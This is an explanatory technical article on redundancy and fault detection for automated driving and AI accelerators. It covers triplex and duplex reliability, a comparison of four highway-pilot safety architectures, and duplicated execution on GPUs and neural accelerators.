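A triplex has a shorter mean time to failure than a single copy. The first of its three copies fails after 1/(3λ) on average. One of the remaining two fails after another 1/(2λ) on average, which leaves the triplex without a working majority. Its mean time to failure is therefore 5/(6λ), compared with 1/λ for a single copy. In the example, the triplex lasts 83,000 hours on average and the single copy 100,000.

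The average lifetime is misleading because a single copy sometimes lasts a very long time, which raises its mean, while a triplex rarely keeps working after a second failure. The triplex is more likely than a single copy to be working until about 0.7/λ, and less likely afterwards. With a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that point comes after about 69,000 hours, or nearly eight years of non-stop operation. Bagchi therefore recommends comparing how long each design stays above a required reliability. By that standard, this kind of redundancy suits aircraft control, where a system may need a reliability of 0.99999 over ten hours.

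Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, compares a single module with a triplex when each module fails once a year on average. If the system must keep its reliability above 95 percent, a single module can run for about 0.05 years and a triplex for about 0.145, nearly three times as long. Malaiya also covers temporary faults, after which a module returns to service. If each module is available 99 percent of the time, at least two of three are available 99.97 percent of the time. This case is closer to a detector whose copies restart after a bit flip.

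Adding more voting copies shortens the average lifetime further. According to University of Houston-Clear Lake's *N-Modular Redundancy*, the mean approaches 0.69/λ as the number of copies grows. The system loses its majority when half the copies have failed, and with very many copies, the time at which this happens is almost certain. The system is therefore extremely reliable before that time and almost sure to have failed after it.

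Comparisons at very long times can therefore mislead designers. *Computer-Aided Design of Fault-Tolerant Hardware Architectures for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2023) calculates the reliability of many combinations of sensors and microcontrollers, each with a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁸ per hour. One check was whether a design was more reliable than a single sensor and microcontroller at time 1/λ. A system that needed two of three sensors and two of three microcontrollers was not. But 1/λ here is 100 million hours, more than 11,000 years, so this check is of little use for cars. Over any realistic service life, the same formulas show that the redundant system is much less likely to fail.

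### Four designs for a highway pilot

Drago and colleagues compared a triplex with three other fail-operational designs for a highway pilot, a system that drives on motorways without human supervision. In all four, duplicated simple units choose the final steering and braking commands. If these units have no usable command, the car performs a stored emergency manoeuvre, such as slowing to a halt along a path computed earlier. In the basic version of the model, this emergency stop succeeds 85 percent of the time.

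In the triplex, three channels each do the whole driving task, from reading the sensors to computing commands. They run different software to reduce shared failures, so the voters allow a tolerance when comparing outputs. This triplex keeps running longer than the one in the formula because, if two channels stop sending output, the voters pass on the output of the last one, even though no other channel can confirm it. If only two channels remain and they disagree, the voters stop sending output and the car makes its emergency stop.

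Two of the other designs divide the work among a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer drives, the checker tests whether the doer's planned path is safe, and the fallback stops the car if the doer fails. The checker can be much simpler than a second driving system because it only has to judge a path the doer has already planned. Simplex designs for learned controllers divide the work similarly.

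In the channel-wise version, one checker monitors both the doer and the fallback, and any detected failure ends the journey. If the fallback fails, the doer stops the car while it still can. If the checker stops responding, the car uses the stored manoeuvre. The layer-wise version has two checkers, one for the doer and one for the fallback. If the fallback's layer fails, the doer can keep driving, supervised by its own checker.

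The fourth design, AD-EYE, also has a main channel, a supervisor and a fallback. Its supervisor uses simplified perception to set limits on how the main channel may drive. If the main channel exceeds them, the fallback takes over, but nothing checks the fallback's path.

### How the model works

Drago and colleagues described each design as a stochastic activity network, a diagram of the states a system can be in and the random events that move it between them. The system starts in a working state and eventually reaches either a safe state, in which the car has stopped under control, or an unsafe one, and stays there. They then used software to calculate the probability of each state after 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 hours, and in the very long run.

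Complex components, such as a driving channel or a checker, fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and simple ones, such as a voter, at 10⁻⁶. In the basic version, 12.5 percent of complex-component failures have a common cause that can disable two or more of these components. A failed complex component produces wrong outputs in 30 percent of cases, which the study calls erratic behaviour, and no output in the rest. An erratic checker may approve a dangerous path or reject a safe one.

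The triplex has one additional parameter, the rate at which healthy channels disagree so much that the voters may find no majority. The study used rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, so even the highest means only one such disagreement in 10,000 hours.

### Which design was safest, and which ran longest?

The table summarises the results of the basic version. The last column covers the very long run, by which time every system has failed in some way.

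| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Time in operation | Chance that it finally ends in a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | Highest | Third longest | Similar to the triplex with rare disagreement |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | Second, after overtaking the triplex with rare disagreement | Second shortest | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Below both doer/checker/fallback designs | Between the two doer/checker/fallback designs | Highest |
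| Triplex, rare disagreement | High at first, then falls more steeply | One of the two longest | Lower than with frequent disagreement |
| Triplex, medium disagreement | Second lowest | One of the two longest | Lower than with frequent disagreement |
| Triplex, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Shortest | Highest of the three triplex versions |

The triplex ran longest when its healthy channels rarely disagreed, but the layer-wise design was safer. The triplex gained some of its running time by continuing with fewer channels, which left it exposed to two erratic channels that agreed with each other, or to a fault in the last channel, when no other was left to check it. In the layer-wise design, a dangerous path gets through only if the checker responsible for it also fails to reject it. That design can also lose its fallback layer without having to use the unreliable emergency stop.

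The channel-wise design stops at the first detected failure, which limits the time it spends in a weakened condition but shortens its operation. With three components that each fail independently at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the first failure occurs after about 33,000 hours on average. If the checker falls silent in 70 percent of its failures and 15 percent of emergency stops fail, silent checker failures alone lead to an unsafe outcome about once in a million hours. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for such systems, about a hundred times stricter. The model is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for showing that any of them is safe enough.

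When disagreements were frequent, the triplex ranked last on both safety and time in operation. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ disagreements per hour, the chance of at least one within 5,000 hours is 39 percent. If each one forced an emergency stop and 15 percent of these stops failed, the car would reach an unsafe state in about 6 percent of cases, not counting component failures. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the figure is less than 0.1 percent.

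This result matters particularly for learned models. If healthy channels falsely disagreed once per million comparisons, as in the earlier tolerance example, the system would stop needlessly about every nine hours. That is roughly a thousand times more often than in the worst case the study modeled, so even the study's "frequent" disagreement requires healthy channels to agree almost perfectly.

The ranking also depends on operating time. A private car driven for one hour a day takes almost 14 years to reach 5,000 hours, so the first part of the comparison matters most for it. In that part, the triplex with rare disagreement had not yet fallen behind the channel-wise design. A robotaxi or a long-distance lorry reaches the later periods much sooner.

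The ranking changes again in the very long run. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design are the most likely to end in a safe stop because they react early. Designs that tolerate several failures are more likely to end in an unsafe failure, but this doesn't make them more dangerous over a normal service life, since most vehicles would be retired long before then.

### Changing the assumptions

Drago and colleagues varied the main parameters to see how far the results depended on them. Raising the share of independent failures to 95 percent shortened the operating time of every design, although the effect was negligible for the triplex with frequent disagreement, and the order of the designs stayed the same. Operating time fell because the model divides a fixed failure rate between independent failures, which can occur in each component separately, and common-cause failures, which arrive as one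 event for the whole group. A larger independent share therefore tends to bring the first failure of any kind sooner. Common-cause failures are still harmful, because one such event can disable several channels together.

As the share of erratic failures rose from 10 to 50 percent, the triplex ran for less time, because a wrong output can break up a majority, while a silent channel only drops out of the vote. The layer-wise design's operating time hardly changed, but its chance of eventually ending in an unsafe state rose more than the triplex's did.

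AD-EYE and the channel-wise design ran longer when more failures were erratic. In both, some silent failures trigger the stored emergency stop immediately, while an erratic failure may lead to a slower, controlled manoeuvre. In AD-EYE, an erratic fallback can also go unnoticed until the car needs it. In that case, the longer operating time reflects a hidden fault rather than better protection.

Varying the emergency stop's success rate between 75 and 95 percent did not change how long the designs ran, because the journey ends whether or not the stop succeeds. It did change how often they ended safely. The effect was largest for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which rely on this stop more than the others do. An engineer who chooses either of them would gain a lot from making the emergency stop more dependable.

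### What the model leaves out

The model assumes constant failure rates, so it ignores wear. It also includes no repair or recovery, so a channel that fails at hour 100 is still broken at hour 35,000. In a real car, a restart could bring back a channel after a transient fault, and a workshop could replace a damaged one. Either would help designs that can keep running with a failed component, because they would spend less time in a weakened state. The model also leaves out the delay between a fault and its detection, so it cannot show whether a design reacts within the fault-tolerant time interval.

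Drago and colleagues gave all complex components the same failure rate, whichever design they belong to, because they had no reliable data to justify different values. This may be unfair to the doer/checker/fallback designs, whose simpler checkers could be more dependable than a full driving channel. Model errors fit the scheme less well, because it assumes that components fail at random moments and stay failed. A network that overlooks people in wheelchairs works on most roads but fails whenever such a person appears. Drago and colleagues did not test their predictions against real vehicles, and their study covers only motorways.

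Three of its five authors work at the University of Florence and two at TTTech Auto, a supplier of safety software for automated vehicles. The chipmaker NXP completed its purchase of TTTech Auto in June 2025 (NXP, 2025). TTTech Auto also started The Autonomous, the industry community whose working group selected the four designs and agreed guidelines for the parameter values. According to *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, that group had already judged doer/checker/fallback designs to be the most suitable. TTTech Auto proposes the channel-wise design for self-driving cars, but in the model that design was neither the safest nor the longest-running, so the results do not simply favour the company's proposal. Drago and colleagues have published the complete models, so others can rerun the comparison with different failure rates.

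## How are copies of a model run side by side on AI hardware?

The reliability formulas assume that copies fail independently. Hardware faults are nearly independent only if the copies share little hardware. Designers can run two copies of the pedestrian detector on computers at opposite ends of the car, or on neighbouring circuits a fraction of a millimetre apart.

### From two computers to two halves of one accelerator

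Two computers in separate housings, each with its own power supply, clock and memory, give the most protection against hardware faults. They may still share a car battery and a camera.

Putting two chips on one board avoids the need for a second housing and some cabling. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful* describes a car computer with two independent packages, each with its own memory, storage and power supply. Malik (2019), in *Details on Tesla's new big beefy chips*, adds that the data feeds are also duplicated and that the cameras run on two separate power supplies. If the cameras all shared one supply, its failure could leave two working chips with no images. Chips on the same board usually share cooling, so overheating can affect both.

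Manufacturers can also put two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, into one package. In *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023) see this as a way to keep faults more independent than on a single die while keeping a fast connection.

Within a single GPU, copies can run on different streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which each have their own arithmetic units, small memories and internal scheduler, so a defect in one SM affects only one copy. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues report in *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* that all SMs share a large second-level cache, the interface to main memory and the kernel scheduler, which assigns work to the SMs. Error-correcting codes protect the cache on some NVIDIA GPUs, but the researchers knew of no redundancy in the kernel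 scheduler.

Copies of a model are least separated when they run on two halves of one accelerator. Each half has its own arithmetic units, but both share one controller and receive the same stream of weights.

| Separation | Each copy has its own | Both copies typically share |
|---|---|---|
| Two computers | Processor, memory, clock, power supply | Car battery, sensors |
| Two chips on one board | Processor, often memory and power supply | Board, cooling, housing |
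| Two regions of one chip | Arithmetic units, small local memories | Power, clock, large cache, memory interface, scheduler |
| Two halves of one accelerator | Arithmetic units and their buffers | Power, clock, memory port, weight stream, controller |

### Staggered execution

Copies on one chip share its power supply, and a brief dip in voltage can make circuits all over the chip compute wrong bits. If both copies are doing the same multiplication at that moment, they may get the same wrong product, and the comparator would then miss the error because the results match.

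Staggered execution runs one copy slightly behind the other so that a voltage dip doesn't cause the same error in both. Suppose copy B is two clock cycles behind copy A. A dip that hits A during step 100 hits B during step 98, so the errors affect different steps and the results don't match. The comparator has to store A's results for two cycles so that it compares the same step from both copies.

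Car microcontrollers already do this with dual-core lockstep, in which two identical processor cores run the same program with a small time shift. Some also lay out the two cores' circuits differently on the silicon, so that a physical disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way.

A delay between the copies helps only against brief disturbances. To reveal permanent faults, the copies must also use different circuits. The car safety standard ISO 26262 does not explain how to measure whether two copies differ enough, and safety experts usually judge this case by case.

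### Two copies on one graphics processor

In 2019, a GPU function could reach the highest automotive safety level if the designer added a second GPU or a different kind of accelerator. A second GPU doubles the hardware cost, and a different accelerator nearly doubles the design and testing work. Alcaide and colleagues therefore examined whether one ordinary GPU could run both copies. They used the cycle described earlier, in which a microcontroller sets up the runs and compares the results.

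The researchers used an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1050 Ti, which has 768 cores grouped into six streaming multiprocessors (SMs). They had no driving benchmark available, so they used programs from Rodinia, a general collection of GPU benchmarks. They launched each kernel twice, once through each of two queues that the GPU can process at the same time.

The copies naturally start at different times because the CPU launches kernels one after another. Over 100 runs of one program, the delay ranged from 9 to 18 microseconds. On a GPU running at about one gigahertz, 9 microseconds is about 9,000 clock cycles. The delay is certain only at the start. The second copy could catch up if the first has to wait for memory, but the researchers assumed that this would not happen.

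Whether two copies run side by side at all depends on the kernel. Alcaide and colleagues distinguished three classes:

- **Short kernels** finish before the CPU has launched the second copy. In the example they measured, each copy ran for less than 5 microseconds.
- **Friendly kernels** leave enough of the GPU free for both copies to run together on different SMs.
- **Heavy kernels** use more than half of the GPU's shared resources, so the second copy cannot start until the first begins to release them.

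When a heavy kernel runs twice, the GPU may assign the same piece of work to the same streaming multiprocessor both times, which would hide a permanent defect in that multiprocessor. Short kernels have the same weakness, but the microcontroller can run them instead. One short kernel took seven times as long on the microcontroller, which is acceptable for such a small task.

Two copies of a friendly kernel generally took less than twice as long as one, while two copies of a heavy kernel took more than twice as long. In the worst case, a nearest-neighbour search program called nn took 32.5 times as long as its unprotected version. Memory access and the comparison of results slowed it down so much, rather than the duplicated arithmetic. One set of its data fitted into the GPU's second-level cache but two did not, so the GPU had to use slower memory. The CPU then had to compare a large set of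 results. For most of the other programs, the comparison took less than 1 percent of the time.

The researchers also rewrote the two heavy programs so that each thread did more work and the kernel occupied less of the GPU at once. The copies then overlapped, but the programs slowed by about another factor of 2.5, so nn took roughly 80 times as long as its unprotected version.

A pedestrian detector would probably avoid the slow comparison, since its output is a short list of boxes. It could still have the cache problem, because two copies need room for two sets of intermediate results. The experiment shows that a designer has to measure the slowdown for the actual network rather than assume a factor of two.

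### Controlling where each copy runs

NVIDIA did not publish how its scheduler distributes work. Alcaide and colleagues had reasoned that kernels from different queues would use different SMs, but they warned in their companion paper on GPU design that matching pieces of work could still run on the same SM at different times. They proposed two scheduler changes that would prevent this.

One policy, HALF, reserves half of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) for each copy. The other, SRRS, runs the copies one after the other and starts them on different SMs. On a GPU with six SMs, the first copy might run its first block of work on SM 1 and its second on SM 2, while the second copy runs the same blocks on SM 4 and SM 5, and so on. Under SRRS, every block therefore runs on two different SMs at different times.

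In a simulated GPU with six SMs, HALF added almost nothing to the running time of nine out of eleven programs and at most 10 percent to the others. SRRS added up to 99 percent. These increases are relative to running two copies under the normal scheduler, so they exclude the time added by the second copy itself. HALF suits friendly kernels, and SRRS suits short and heavy ones, whose copies would hardly have overlapped anyway.

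A faulty scheduler could remove this protection by sending both copies to the same SM. This would not itself cause a wrong result, but a later defect in that SM might then go undetected. Alcaide and colleagues therefore call for regular tests of the scheduler.

Both policies need changes that only the GPU manufacturer can make. Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues (2023) achieved a similar separation on existing hardware in *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs*. A program on an Intel GPU can find out which hardware thread it is running on. The software starts exactly as many threads as the hardware has, and each thread uses its location to select its work. Half of the threads run one copy and the other half run the second, which guarantees that the copies use physically different execution units. The researchers describe the overhead as acceptable.

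Andriotis (2023), in *Increased reliability on Intel GPUs via software diverse redundancy*, used four steps to separate the sources of this overhead. The first ran one copy on half of the GPU's resources and let the scheduler choose where. The second forced that copy into a fixed half to measure the overhead of controlling its location. The third duplicated the work, and the fourth forced the two copies into separate halves. Faults in the shared clock or power network could still affect both copies.

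*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* instead makes small changes to each copy's input, such as adding a little random noise to the image. This should work on almost any processor. The copies then calculate with different numbers, so a disturbance that hits the same operation in both is less likely to produce identical errors. But even without a fault, the copies' outputs no longer match bit for bit, so the comparator needs a tolerance to check whether their bounding boxes mean the same thing.

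The system also needs a way to start the copies and react if one fails. Abella and colleagues propose a "safety island", a small, well-protected controller that manages redundant runs on a larger chip. A safety island built into the larger chip can respond almost immediately, but designers have to adapt it to every new chip. Putting it on a separate die makes it easier to reuse, but it then has less access to the larger chip's internal signals and reacts more slowly.

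Copies on one GPU can also crash together. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) examines 19 kinds of fault under MPS, NVIDIA's software that lets several programs share a GPU. The researchers changed the driver, the software that controls the GPU, so that a memory-access fault stops only the program that caused it. Faults in an SM are harder to contain, so for these the researchers keep a standby program ready to take over. In their test, the standby program restored full throughput in 355 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 images per second would take more than ten images in that time, and the delay would use up most of the half-second that Qutub and colleagues took as the critical time for an object detector.

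### Pairing circuits inside an accelerator

The GPU methods mostly use software to add redundancy to hardware that was not designed for it. Several accelerators from 2025 and 2026 instead have the pairing and comparison built into their circuits. They can check results many times during one run of a network and turn the checking off when a task does not need it.

*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) modifies an accelerator for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. The accelerator's arithmetic units form 12 rows. In checked mode, pairs of neighbouring rows compute the same result, and a checker compares the two copies before the accelerator stores one. The accelerator reads each input once and copies it for the second row, which avoids extra memory traffic. All rows receive the same weights, so each arithmetic unit checks a parity bit to detect a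 weight corrupted on the way.

Protecting only the data in this way added 2.3 percent to the chip area and reduced the share of injected faults that caused a failure from 7.08 to 0.65 percent. Most of the remaining failures came from the control circuits, and protecting these as well raised the extra area to 25.2 percent. With both kinds of protection, none of one million injected faults led to a wrong result or a hang, but about one in eight triggered a restart of the whole matrix multiplication.

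*FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) describes an accelerator that can group its processing elements in pairs or in threes. Groups of three use majority voting. Unusually, when the two results in a pair differ, the accelerator combines them rather than stopping or repeating the calculation. It can either average them or set every bit on which they disagree to zero.

Suppose the correct value is 12 and a bit flip has turned one copy into 76. The average is 44, which is wrong but closer to 12. In binary, the two values differ only in the bit worth 64, so setting that bit to zero restores 12 exactly. If the correct value had been 76 and the flip had produced 12, the same rule would have wrongly given 12. Pairs therefore limit the damage but don't always remove it. This may be good enough for a layer in which small errors rarely change the final boxes, but it gives up the duplex's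 main strength, which is withholding a result when the two copies disagree.

### Safe-NEureka

*Safe-NEureka* applies the same idea to satellites, where one small computer has to handle very different tasks. An error in collision avoidance could destroy the satellite, whereas a program that discards cloudy photographs has to process a lot of data but does little harm if it makes an error.

The designers divided the accelerator's four-by-four grid of processing elements into two halves of eight. In fast mode, the halves work on different tiles, which are small sections of a layer's output. In checked mode, both halves compute the same tile, with the second half running one clock cycle behind the first (2 nanoseconds at the design's clock speed of 500 MHz). The accelerator compares every bit of the two results before writing the tile to memory.

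The parts that serve both halves need their own protection. Error-correcting codes cover the memory and the connections to it, and the controller exists in three copies with a voter. Triplication and the added control logic made the controller 3.4 times as large, but it takes up only about a tenth of the accelerator. The accelerator's total area grew by 15 percent, from 0.235 to 0.271 square millimetres, whereas a complete second accelerator would have added at least 100 percent.

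#### Recovery from a detected error

The accelerator uses counters to keep track of which data to load next. In checked mode, a second set of counters stays at the start of the current tile until the two results match. If they do not match, the accelerator:

1. discards the tile before any of it reaches memory,
2. goes back to the saved starting point,
3. loads the inputs again and recomputes the tile in both halves,
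4. compares the new results, and repeats the process if they still differ.

This takes 630 clock cycles, or about 1.3 microseconds, for a 3×3 convolution (a common type of layer) with 64 input channels. Repeating the tile does not fix a permanent defect, so the system also needs a time limit after which it stops retrying.

A simpler design would let software restart the whole layer. In simulation, restarting halved the speed at 2,000 faults per second, whereas repeating single tiles halved it only at a million. Both rates are unrealistically high. *Safe-NEureka* cites an estimate for low Earth orbit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day, at which the accelerator's 128-kilobyte working memory would have one flip in about five years. Even at the rate it gives for an extreme solar event in a much higher orbit, the memory would have only one flip every eight seconds. In practice, repeating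 a tile is better because recovery takes a short, known time, which an engineer can include in the fault-tolerant time interval.

#### Results and costs

The original accelerator produced a wrong result after 6.5 to 7.6 percent of the simulated faults. In checked mode, the figure fell to between 0.20 and 0.25 percent, a reduction of about 96 percent. The accelerator corrected every error it detected. Nearly all remaining failures came from faults in the voters or the error-correction circuits.

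Each simulation contained one fault in one place, so the 96 percent figure does not measure how well a one-cycle delay protects against a voltage dip across both halves. Wiese and colleagues also injected single faults and left out the circuits that distribute the clock and reset signals. These tests give good evidence about local faults, such as those caused by a particle strike, but little about disturbances that affect both copies.

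The table gives the costs for a 3×3 convolution, compared with the original accelerator.

| | Fast mode | Checked mode |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower | 48% lower |
| Energy efficiency | 11% lower | 53% lower |
| Time for the layer (originally 20.4 µs) | 21.4 µs | 38.9 µs |
| Energy for the layer (originally 4.45 µJ) | 5.0 µJ | 9.4 µJ |

Checked mode takes slightly less than twice as long because only the arithmetic needs double the clock cycles. Loading the inputs takes 41 percent more cycles, and the comparison adds 24. Fast mode also has some overhead because the triplicated controller and the error-correcting codes remain active. This overhead varies by layer and reached about 13 percent for depthwise convolution.

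The designers also simulated complete networks. One network, which decides whether a 96×96-pixel image contains a person, took 2.89 milliseconds in fast mode and 5.22 milliseconds in checked mode. Both times are far below the 33 milliseconds between camera images, but a detector that draws boxes around objects in a full-size road scene needs a much larger network.

### Switching between checked and fast modes

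Switching modes lets a designer use redundancy only for critical tasks. Suppose an accelerator in a car has 33 milliseconds for each image. In fast mode, the pedestrian detector takes 10 milliseconds and less critical tasks take 12. If checking doubles the running time, checking everything would take 44 milliseconds, which is too long. Checking only the detector would bring the total to 32 milliseconds, which fits but leaves almost no time for a retry.

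*Safe-NEureka* can change modes only while it is idle. A processor writes the new mode to a register, and later jobs run in that mode without any change to the application. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) describes a group of general-purpose processor cores for use in space that can work separately, in pairs or in threes. The cores enter or leave a redundant mode in fewer than 400 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond at their top speed of 430 MHz, so they could switch many times during one camera image.

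| Design | What forms a group | Speed in checked mode, compared with fast mode | Response to a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* | Two or three processor cores | 53% in pairs, 36% in threes | Hardware recovery in 24 cycles |
| Wiese and colleagues | Neighbouring rows of arithmetic units | 50% | Repeats the whole matrix multiplication |
| Cherezova and colleagues | Neighbouring processing elements | Roughly 50% in pairs, 25–33% in threes | Compromise value in pairs, vote in threes |
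| *Safe-NEureka* | Two halves of the accelerator | 55% for a 3×3 convolution | Repeats one tile |

Cherezova and colleagues also switch modes within a single network. They first simulate faults in each layer to measure how much those faults damage the final answer. The accelerator then runs three copies of the most vulnerable layers and one or two copies of the others. Depending on the layers, this can be up to three times as fast as fully protecting every layer. The method relies on an accurate simulation, which engineers would have to repeat after retraining the detector, because new weights can change which layers are vulnerable.

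Switching also introduces a new way to fail. If a bit flip or a software mistake selects fast mode for the pedestrian detector, the detector still produces its boxes on time, but nothing compares them. Wiese and colleagues protect their accelerator's settings with parity bits, which reveal a flipped bit but not a wrong setting that the software wrote. A supervising microcontroller could catch that error by reading back the active mode before it accepts a list of boxes.

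## What can be checked by running a model twice on the same processor?

A car with a single ordinary processor can check its pedestrian detector by running it twice on every image and comparing the outputs. The staggered copies described above occupy separate units, but two runs on one processor may use the same circuits, which limits the faults a comparison can reveal.

### Two runs, and a third only on disagreement

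For each image, the system:

1. saves the image, runs the network and stores the list of boxes,
2. clears the intermediate results and runs the network again on the saved image,
3. compares the two lists and releases one of them if they match,
4. runs the network a third time if they differ, and releases the result that two of the three runs support.

If all three results differ, the system goes to its safe state.

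Suppose a particle disturbs one multiplication in the first run, and the detector leaves a person off its list. The disturbance has passed by the second run, so the second list includes the person and the two lists differ. The third run agrees with the second, and the system outputs the correct list. If this happens once in a million images, the detector runs barely more than twice per image on average, but the deadline must still allow time for three runs.

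As with a retry in a duplex, the system should check or reload the weights before the third run. Otherwise, a weight damaged after the first run could make the second and third results wrong in the same way, and they would outvote the correct first result. If the weight was damaged before the first run, the first two results agree and the system does not do a third run.

A comparison also requires both runs to produce a result. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) notes that duplicating instructions catches wrong data but does little against control-flow faults, such as those that make a program hang. A timer has to catch these. Flad and colleagues describe a test in which an ARM processor ran redundant threads under neutron irradiation. The software detected and corrected every silent corruption observed, but the processor hung more often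 because the threads lost synchronisation.

### How much a second run catches

Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, measured plain re-execution on Autoware, an open-source driving system. They injected bit flips into the processors' working state and counted how often an error reached the final driving output. Running each software module twice reduced that share from 46.5 percent without protection to 11.7 percent. In a simulated drone, re-execution reduced the share of failed missions from 12.2 to 3.0 percent. It prevented about three quarters of these output errors and mission failures, while a triplex on separate hardware prevented all of them.

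Wan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to corrupted inputs. A driving system is a chain of modules, and if an error damages the data passed from one module to the next, running the receiving module twice produces the same wrong answer both times. Saving a protected copy of the camera image does not prevent this in later modules. Each handover needs its own check, such as a checksum.

The second run raised the driving system's total computing time from 164 to 347 milliseconds. The test vehicle, travelling at 5.6 metres per second, could then avoid obstacles only if they were at least 6.05 metres away, up from 5 metres.

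Most of that time went into modules that tolerate errors fairly well. One vision module took 42 milliseconds, while each of the three control modules at the end of the chain took less than 0.1. Of the errors in the last control module, 80 percent reached the output. Running only the control modules twice would add almost no running time, but it would leave the pedestrian detector unchecked.

### When a permanent defect repeats itself

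Many AI accelerators hold each weight in a small register next to the multiplier that uses it. *FLARE* (2026) models a damaged register as adding an error *e* to the weight *w*, so the unit multiplies every input *x* by *w* + *e*. If the second run puts the same weight in the same unit, it computes the same wrong product, so comparing the two runs does not reveal the error.

Real defects are often less regular. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 servers that Google had withdrawn as defective or suspected defective. Their tool takes an ordinary program, duplicates selected instructions and compares the two results. The tests identified 100 defective servers. On one set of test programs, the duplicated instructions exposed 89 defective servers, while the programs' own checks of their final outputs exposed 64.

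In 24 percent of the detections in a closely studied group of servers, both instructions gave wrong results, probably because they used the same damaged component, but the results differed. Vavelidou and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing state of the processor, including its voltages and the instructions it has just executed. Even with fixed inputs, one server took anywhere from seconds to almost an hour to produce its first detected error. A permanent defect can therefore make a whole program go wrong in one run and not in the next.

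Running a pedestrian detector twice may not work as well. The processors tested were general-purpose, and an accelerator that repeats a fixed schedule may vary less between runs. Manufacturers' tests had also removed many chips with perfectly repeatable errors, which are easier to find. Finally, a data centre needs to catch only one error in many hours of testing to withdraw a server, whereas a car needs to catch the particular error that hides a pedestrian.

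### Making the second run different

One remedy is to place each weight in a different unit on the second run. A damaged unit then corrupts different parts of the two calculations, so the results will usually differ. The GPU scheduling policy that starts the second copy on different multiprocessors does this. Once the system has located a defect, it can also avoid the damaged part permanently. *Oobleck* (Wilks, Li and Balkind, 2025) splits an accelerator into stages and uses software to do the work of a broken stage. Its accelerator for Fourier transforms was 13.5 times as fast as software when healthy and about 5 times as fast with one broken stage. The paper does not test neural networks, and its method relies on some other mechanism to detect the fault.

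Changing the form of the data can expose a defect even when both runs use the same unit. Suppose a damaged adder always sets the bit worth 4 to zero. A correct sum of 6, or 0110 in binary, becomes 0010, which is 2. For the second run, the system doubles the inputs and halves the result. The sum should be 12, or 1100, but the adder returns 1000, which is 8. Halving gives 4, which differs from the first result and reveals the defect. The method needs spare range because doubling can overflow an 8-bit number. Adding noise to the image, as mentioned earlier for parallel copies, can also expose a defect if the comparator allows a tolerance.

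Neither remedy reliably exposes a corrupted weight, because both runs start from the same wrong number. The system has to fetch the weights again from a source the fault has not reached. Main memory still holds the right value if the flip occurred in a small memory on the chip, but if it occurred in main memory, the system needs another copy, for instance in permanent storage. Vavelidou and colleagues found some defects only when they cleared the processor's caches and forced it to read from main memory. Doing this for every memory instruction made programs about 42 times slower, but a detector would need to do it only once per run.

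Reloading everything for each image may still take too long. A network with 50 megabytes of weights takes 50 milliseconds to load at one gigabyte per second, which is longer than the interval between camera images. Checking the weights in place avoids the transfer. Rajagede and Santriaji's design stores several different models, along with the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If the weights are 3 and 5, the stored sum is 8. A bit flip that turns 5 into 13 makes the sum 16, which reveals the error but not which weight is wrong. The system then stops computing the later layers but keeps checking their weights for further damage.

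Tests with random flips also underestimate the worst case. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. A handful of deliberately chosen flips in the stored weights could stop a simulated robot from completing any of its tasks, while hundreds of random ones did no harm. Running the damaged model twice would produce the same wrong movements both times, so comparing the runs would not detect the damage.

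### DiverseAV: two instances and alternate frames

*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes DiverseAV, a system that runs two instances of the same driving software on one computer. One instance processes the even-numbered camera frames and the other processes the odd-numbered ones. Because each handles half the images, the two together do hardly more computation than a single instance processing every frame.

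Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene but contain different numbers. If the red, green and blue values of a grey pixel all change from 95 to 96, the eye sees no difference, but 18 of the pixel's 24 bits change. In KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings, the median change between frames was 8 bits per pixel, while the centre of an object typically moved by 5 pixels. A transient fault normally affects one instance, while a permanent fault affects both. Because the two instances work with different numbers, a permanent fault is likely to make them produce different wrong commands.

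DiverseAV compares the instances' steering, throttle and brake commands. Healthy instances disagree slightly, so the designers set the limits at the largest differences recorded during three long drives without faults. The limits depend on how the car is moving; those for throttle and brake, for example, vary with speed and acceleration. The system averages the differences over the last few frames, three in the best-performing version, so that a brief disagreement when the car switches from accelerating to braking does not raise an alarm.

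The car follows whichever instance received the latest frame. Unlike in a normal duplex, a faulty instance therefore controls the car half the time until the alarm. This is tolerable only if the alarm comes before the wrong commands move the car far off course.

#### Injecting the faults

Jha and colleagues tested DiverseAV in the driving simulator CARLA, with three front cameras at 40 frames per second. The driving software used a neural network to choose points for the car to follow and a conventional controller to steer towards them. In one test scene, the vehicle 25 metres ahead braked hard. In another, a car cut in from the next lane with little warning. In the third, two vehicles collided in front of the simulated car.

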